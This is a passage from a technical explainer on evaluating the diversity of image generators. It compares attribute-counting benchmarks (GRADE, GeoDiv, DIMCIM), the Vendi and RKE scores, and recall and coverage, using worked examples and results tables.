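A viewer can judge realism from a single picture and some knowledge of the world, for example by noticing a hand with six fingers. To notice that an attribute is missing, the viewer has to remember the whole set and know what a real collection would contain. The drop in accuracy from 82.5% to 53.3% suggests that keeping track of a set becomes difficult with as few as eight images.

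Small sets also contain too little information. If 1% of real photographs show some attribute, 92% of random sets of eight real photographs will not include it, so its absence from eight generated images is almost no evidence about the generator. To be 95% confident that the generator produces the attribute less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 images without it. For a threshold of 0.1%, the number rises to about 3,000, and both sets are too large to compare by eye.

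### Counting attributes automatically

A program can count attributes in thousands of images if someone specifies what to count. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) had a language model list the attributes of 100 common things, such as the shape of a cookie, and the possible values of each attribute. They generated 600 images of each thing from six prompts that did not specify these attributes, and used GPT-4o to record the value shown in each image.

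The score is the entropy of the recorded values divided by its maximum possible value. It is 0 if every cookie has the same shape and 1 if all the listed shapes are equally common. If there were only two listed shapes and 98% of the cookies were round, it would be 0.14.

On GRADE, none of the twelve text-to-image models tested scored higher than Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 0.64. SDXL scored 0.59, SDXL-Turbo 0.52, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev both scored 0.47. Astolfi and colleagues also found that conditional diversity fell from the early models to SDXL. This agreement is useful because GRADE does not measure distances between embeddings.

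The score measures how evenly a model uses the listed values. Most real cookies are round, so a model that reproduced its training data perfectly could still get a low score. Measuring recall therefore requires a separate comparison with real images.

The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o matched the majority of three human raters on 90.2% of 1,000 images. If a model made only round cookies, but a tenth of the labels were wrong and spread evenly over five other shapes, each of those shapes would seem to make up 2% of the output, and the score would be 0.27 instead of 0. In practice the effect may be smaller for repetitive models. On images of cakes, GPT-4o agreed with people 99.5% of the time for SDXL-Turbo but only 88% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

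Counting attributes can reveal gaps that don't show in a single score. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 160,000 generated images of ten everyday things in 16 countries. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone. Across the four models tested, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved one. The labelling model's answers matched people's on 86% of 240 questions about such details.

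### What a model makes and what it can make

A model may leave out an attribute because it can't produce it or because the prompt doesn't name it. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. Its Does-It Metric uses generic prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and its Can-It Metric uses prompts that name an attribute, such as "A metal table in a living room".

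Both start with a vision-language model that estimates the probability that an image shows, for example, a metal table. Let s̄(a) be the average probability for attribute value *a* over all images from a prompt *p*, and let *m* be the number of possible values. The score for *a* is its average minus the average for the other values:

$$S(p,a)=\bar{s}(a)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\ne a}\bar{s}(b)$$

The Does-It Metric is 1 minus the average magnitude of *S* over the generic prompts. It is 1 when all values are equally common. The Can-It Metric is the average of *S* for the requested value.

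Suppose a refrigerator can be one of four colours and a model always makes it white. *S* is 1 for white and −1/3 for each other colour, so the Does-It Metric is 0.5. With ten colours it would be 0.8, although the model would be just as repetitive. The metric would also be 1 for images so poor that no colour was recognisable. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, but scores can be compared between models that make recognisable images from the same prompts.

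The benchmark has 30 kinds of object from COCO, 494 attribute values and 14,641 prompts that name one. These are the results at a guidance scale of 7.5:

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (proprietary) | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

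The larger models varied attributes slightly less by default but were better at producing them on request. Stronger guidance had the same effect. As Flow-Int's guidance scale rose from 2.0 to 7.5, its Does-It score fell from 0.839 to 0.802 and its Can-It score rose from 0.261 to 0.315.

A coverage score combines a model's ability to make a kind of image with its tendency to do so unprompted. Suppose a tenth of the refrigerators in a reference set are red. Model A can't make red ones, and model B makes them only when the prompt specifies red. If the prompt is "a refrigerator" and the embedding separates colours well, both models have a coverage of about 0.88 with k = 5. Prompts that mention the colours would raise B's score but not A's. Rewriting prompts could therefore fix B, but A probably needs more training.

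Teotia and colleagues also tested how closely default images follow the training data. They trained a version of Flow-Int on CC12M alone, found the training images that showed each object, and scored their attributes the same way as those of the generated images. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were common and wooden bowls were rare in both sets of images. Part of the correlation may come from the labelling model, because if it applies the label "ceramic" too often, it will do so in both sets.

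Flying birds were one exception. They were fairly common in the training images, but the default images rarely showed them. Some of the prompts may have suggested a perched bird, since they kept the settings of the original COCO captions. If they didn't, the model failed to reproduce a common kind of training image by default, and adding more such images to the training set might not help.

The opposite failure also occurred. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made birds with closed wings by default but had trouble making them when prompted to, and Flow-Int had the same problem with full refrigerators. A low Can-It score may therefore mean that the model can produce the image but doesn't follow the prompt. Recall as defined in 2019 would count these birds as covered, because the model does make them.

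### The Vendi score and RKE

Reference-free scores measure how varied the generated images are among themselves. To compute the Vendi score of *n* images, the evaluator makes an *n* by *n* table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for identical images, and divides it by *n*. The eigenvalues of this table, λ, add up to 1. If the images form groups that are identical inside and have no similarity to one another, the eigenvalues are simply each group's share of the images. The Vendi score and the Rényi kernel entropy score (RKE) combine them differently:

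$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr),\qquad \text{RKE}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

| Set of images | Vendi score | RKE |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one dog | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies of a dog and one cat | 1.75 | 1.6 |
| Two copies of a dog and two of a cat | 2 | 2 |
| Four unrelated images | 4 | 4 |
| 90 copies of a dog and ten other unrelated animals | 1.74 | 1.23 |

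The last set contains eleven kinds of animal but scores lower than the set with three dogs and a cat. Both scores give little weight to rare images, and RKE gives them less. By contrast, recall as defined in 2019 ignores proportions.

RKE is easier to compute than the Vendi score because it doesn't require eigenvalues. It equals 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs of images. Farnia and colleagues could not compute exact Vendi scores for more than about 20,000 images.

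Neither score is literally a count of kinds. Real ImageNet photographs come from 1,000 classes but have an RKE of only 37, because even unrelated photographs have some similarity. Farnia and colleagues' similarity formula has a bandwidth, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The scores depend on the bandwidth as much as coverage depends on its cut-off. If the bandwidth is very large, every set scores close to 1, and if it is very small, every set without duplicates scores close to *n*.

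Researchers can also choose a similarity measure that focuses on one attribute. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) introduces one that takes a short text naming the aspect to compare. Two cars might score high for colour and low for the direction they face. *T-DIG* (2026) uses this measure inside the Vendi score to measure how much a set of images varies in, say, lighting or pose. The method depends on the similarity measure keeping the aspects separate, and *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* acknowledges that they can be entangled.

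### Why generated sets score below real ones

Farnia and colleagues found that real images had higher Vendi scores than generated ones at every sample size they tested. Equal sample sizes matter because the score tends to rise with the number of images. Suppose half the images in a collection are copies of one cat picture and half are copies of one dog picture. The collection's true score is 2. A random sample of two images scores 2 if it has one of each and 1 if both are the same, and each outcome happens half the time.

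They use the same idea to prove that the expected logarithm of the score cannot fall as the sample grows. If we remove one image at random from a set, the average of the possible similarity structures is that of the full set. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this average is at least the average of the entropies. The smaller sets therefore can't be more varied on average than the full one.

They attribute the shortfall in generated images to the same effect in finite training sets. The expected entropy of a large sample of *n* images from *r* equally common kinds is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n). With 1,000 kinds and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, this would lower the score by only 0.04%. This effect can therefore explain a loss of very fine variety, where the number of kinds approaches the number of images, but not the loss of whole classes or common poses.

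The study compares real and generated sets of equal size and averages the results over several random subsets, but it doesn't correct the scores for finite samples. Its proposed remedies change the generator or its output. One adds a reward for entropy during training, and another steers each new image away from earlier ones.

A third remedy gives some generated images more weight than others. With 10,000 or fewer images, this raised the Vendi score from 886 to 947 for BigGAN on ImageNet and from 194 to 237 for the Projected GAN on portraits. The Fréchet distance to real images fell in both cases. But reweighting adds no new images, so a higher Vendi score doesn't necessarily mean that the generator can produce a wider variety of images.

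### Where the scores disagree

The portrait results from Farnia and colleagues show how much reference-free scores can differ from recall and coverage. InsGen is a GAN, and Efficient-vdVAE is a variational autoencoder, which generates images by decoding random codes.

| Generator | Improved recall | Coverage | Vendi score | RKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | 0.44 | 0.74 | 295 | 10.2 |
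| StyleGAN-XL | 0.42 | 0.61 | 344 | 10.5 |
| InsGen | 0.14 | 0.51 | 291 | 10.4 |
| Efficient-vdVAE | 0.14 | 0.52 | 153 | 7.2 |

InsGen and Efficient-vdVAE are almost level on improved recall and coverage, but InsGen's Vendi score is nearly twice as high. The gap may come from a difference in realism, which Salvy and colleagues measured with Clipped Density. Efficient-vdVAE scored 0.42, the highest of the nine portrait generators they tested, and InsGen scored 0.12. Efficient-vdVAE probably makes typical faces that are each close to many real ones, while InsGen's faces are more spread out but often unlike real ones.

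Among the six ImageNet generators, latent diffusion ranks first on RKE and StyleGAN-XL second, the reverse of their order on coverage. When StyleGAN-XL was trained on a tenth of ImageNet, its coverage barely fell, but its RKE dropped from 31 to 15.

Counted attributes also agree only weakly with recall. Rassin and colleagues measured how far the attributes in generated images differed from those in LAION, the collection used to train the early Stable Diffusion models. For three of those models, this difference had a correlation with recall of −0.15 to −0.20. A larger difference is worse and a higher recall is better, so a negative correlation is what we would expect if the two measures agreed, although Rassin and colleagues describe the result as a sharp contrast between them.

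### Which gaps each check can find

| Check | An attribute that someone has named | A gap that nobody has named |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison of small sets | Yes, if the attribute is common | Rarely |
| Counted attributes | Yes, if the labelling is accurate | No |
| Vendi score or RKE | Only if its absence narrows the set, unless the similarity measure targets it | Only if it narrows the set |
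| Recall or coverage | Only if the embedding encodes it | Yes, if the embedding encodes it |

Suppose a generator produces foxes in place of all the cats in its training data, and the foxes are as varied as the cats were. The Vendi score could stay the same, because it doesn't compare the generated images with the training data. Coverage would fall if the embedding separates cats from foxes. A count of species would reveal the missing cats, but GRADE discards values that are not on its list, so it could leave the foxes out of the count.

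If a generator made every cat face left, counting attributes would reveal this only if direction were one of the attributes counted. Coverage might reveal it without anyone specifying direction, but not if it were computed with an embedding trained to ignore mirror images.

An evaluator can use coverage to find attributes that a model may underproduce, then count them to check. They first look through the real images that a coverage score marks as uncovered and name an attribute many of them share, such as glasses or a side view. They then count that attribute in the real images and in a new, larger sample of generated ones. For a text-to-image model, they can also ask for the attribute in the prompt to see whether the model can produce it at all.
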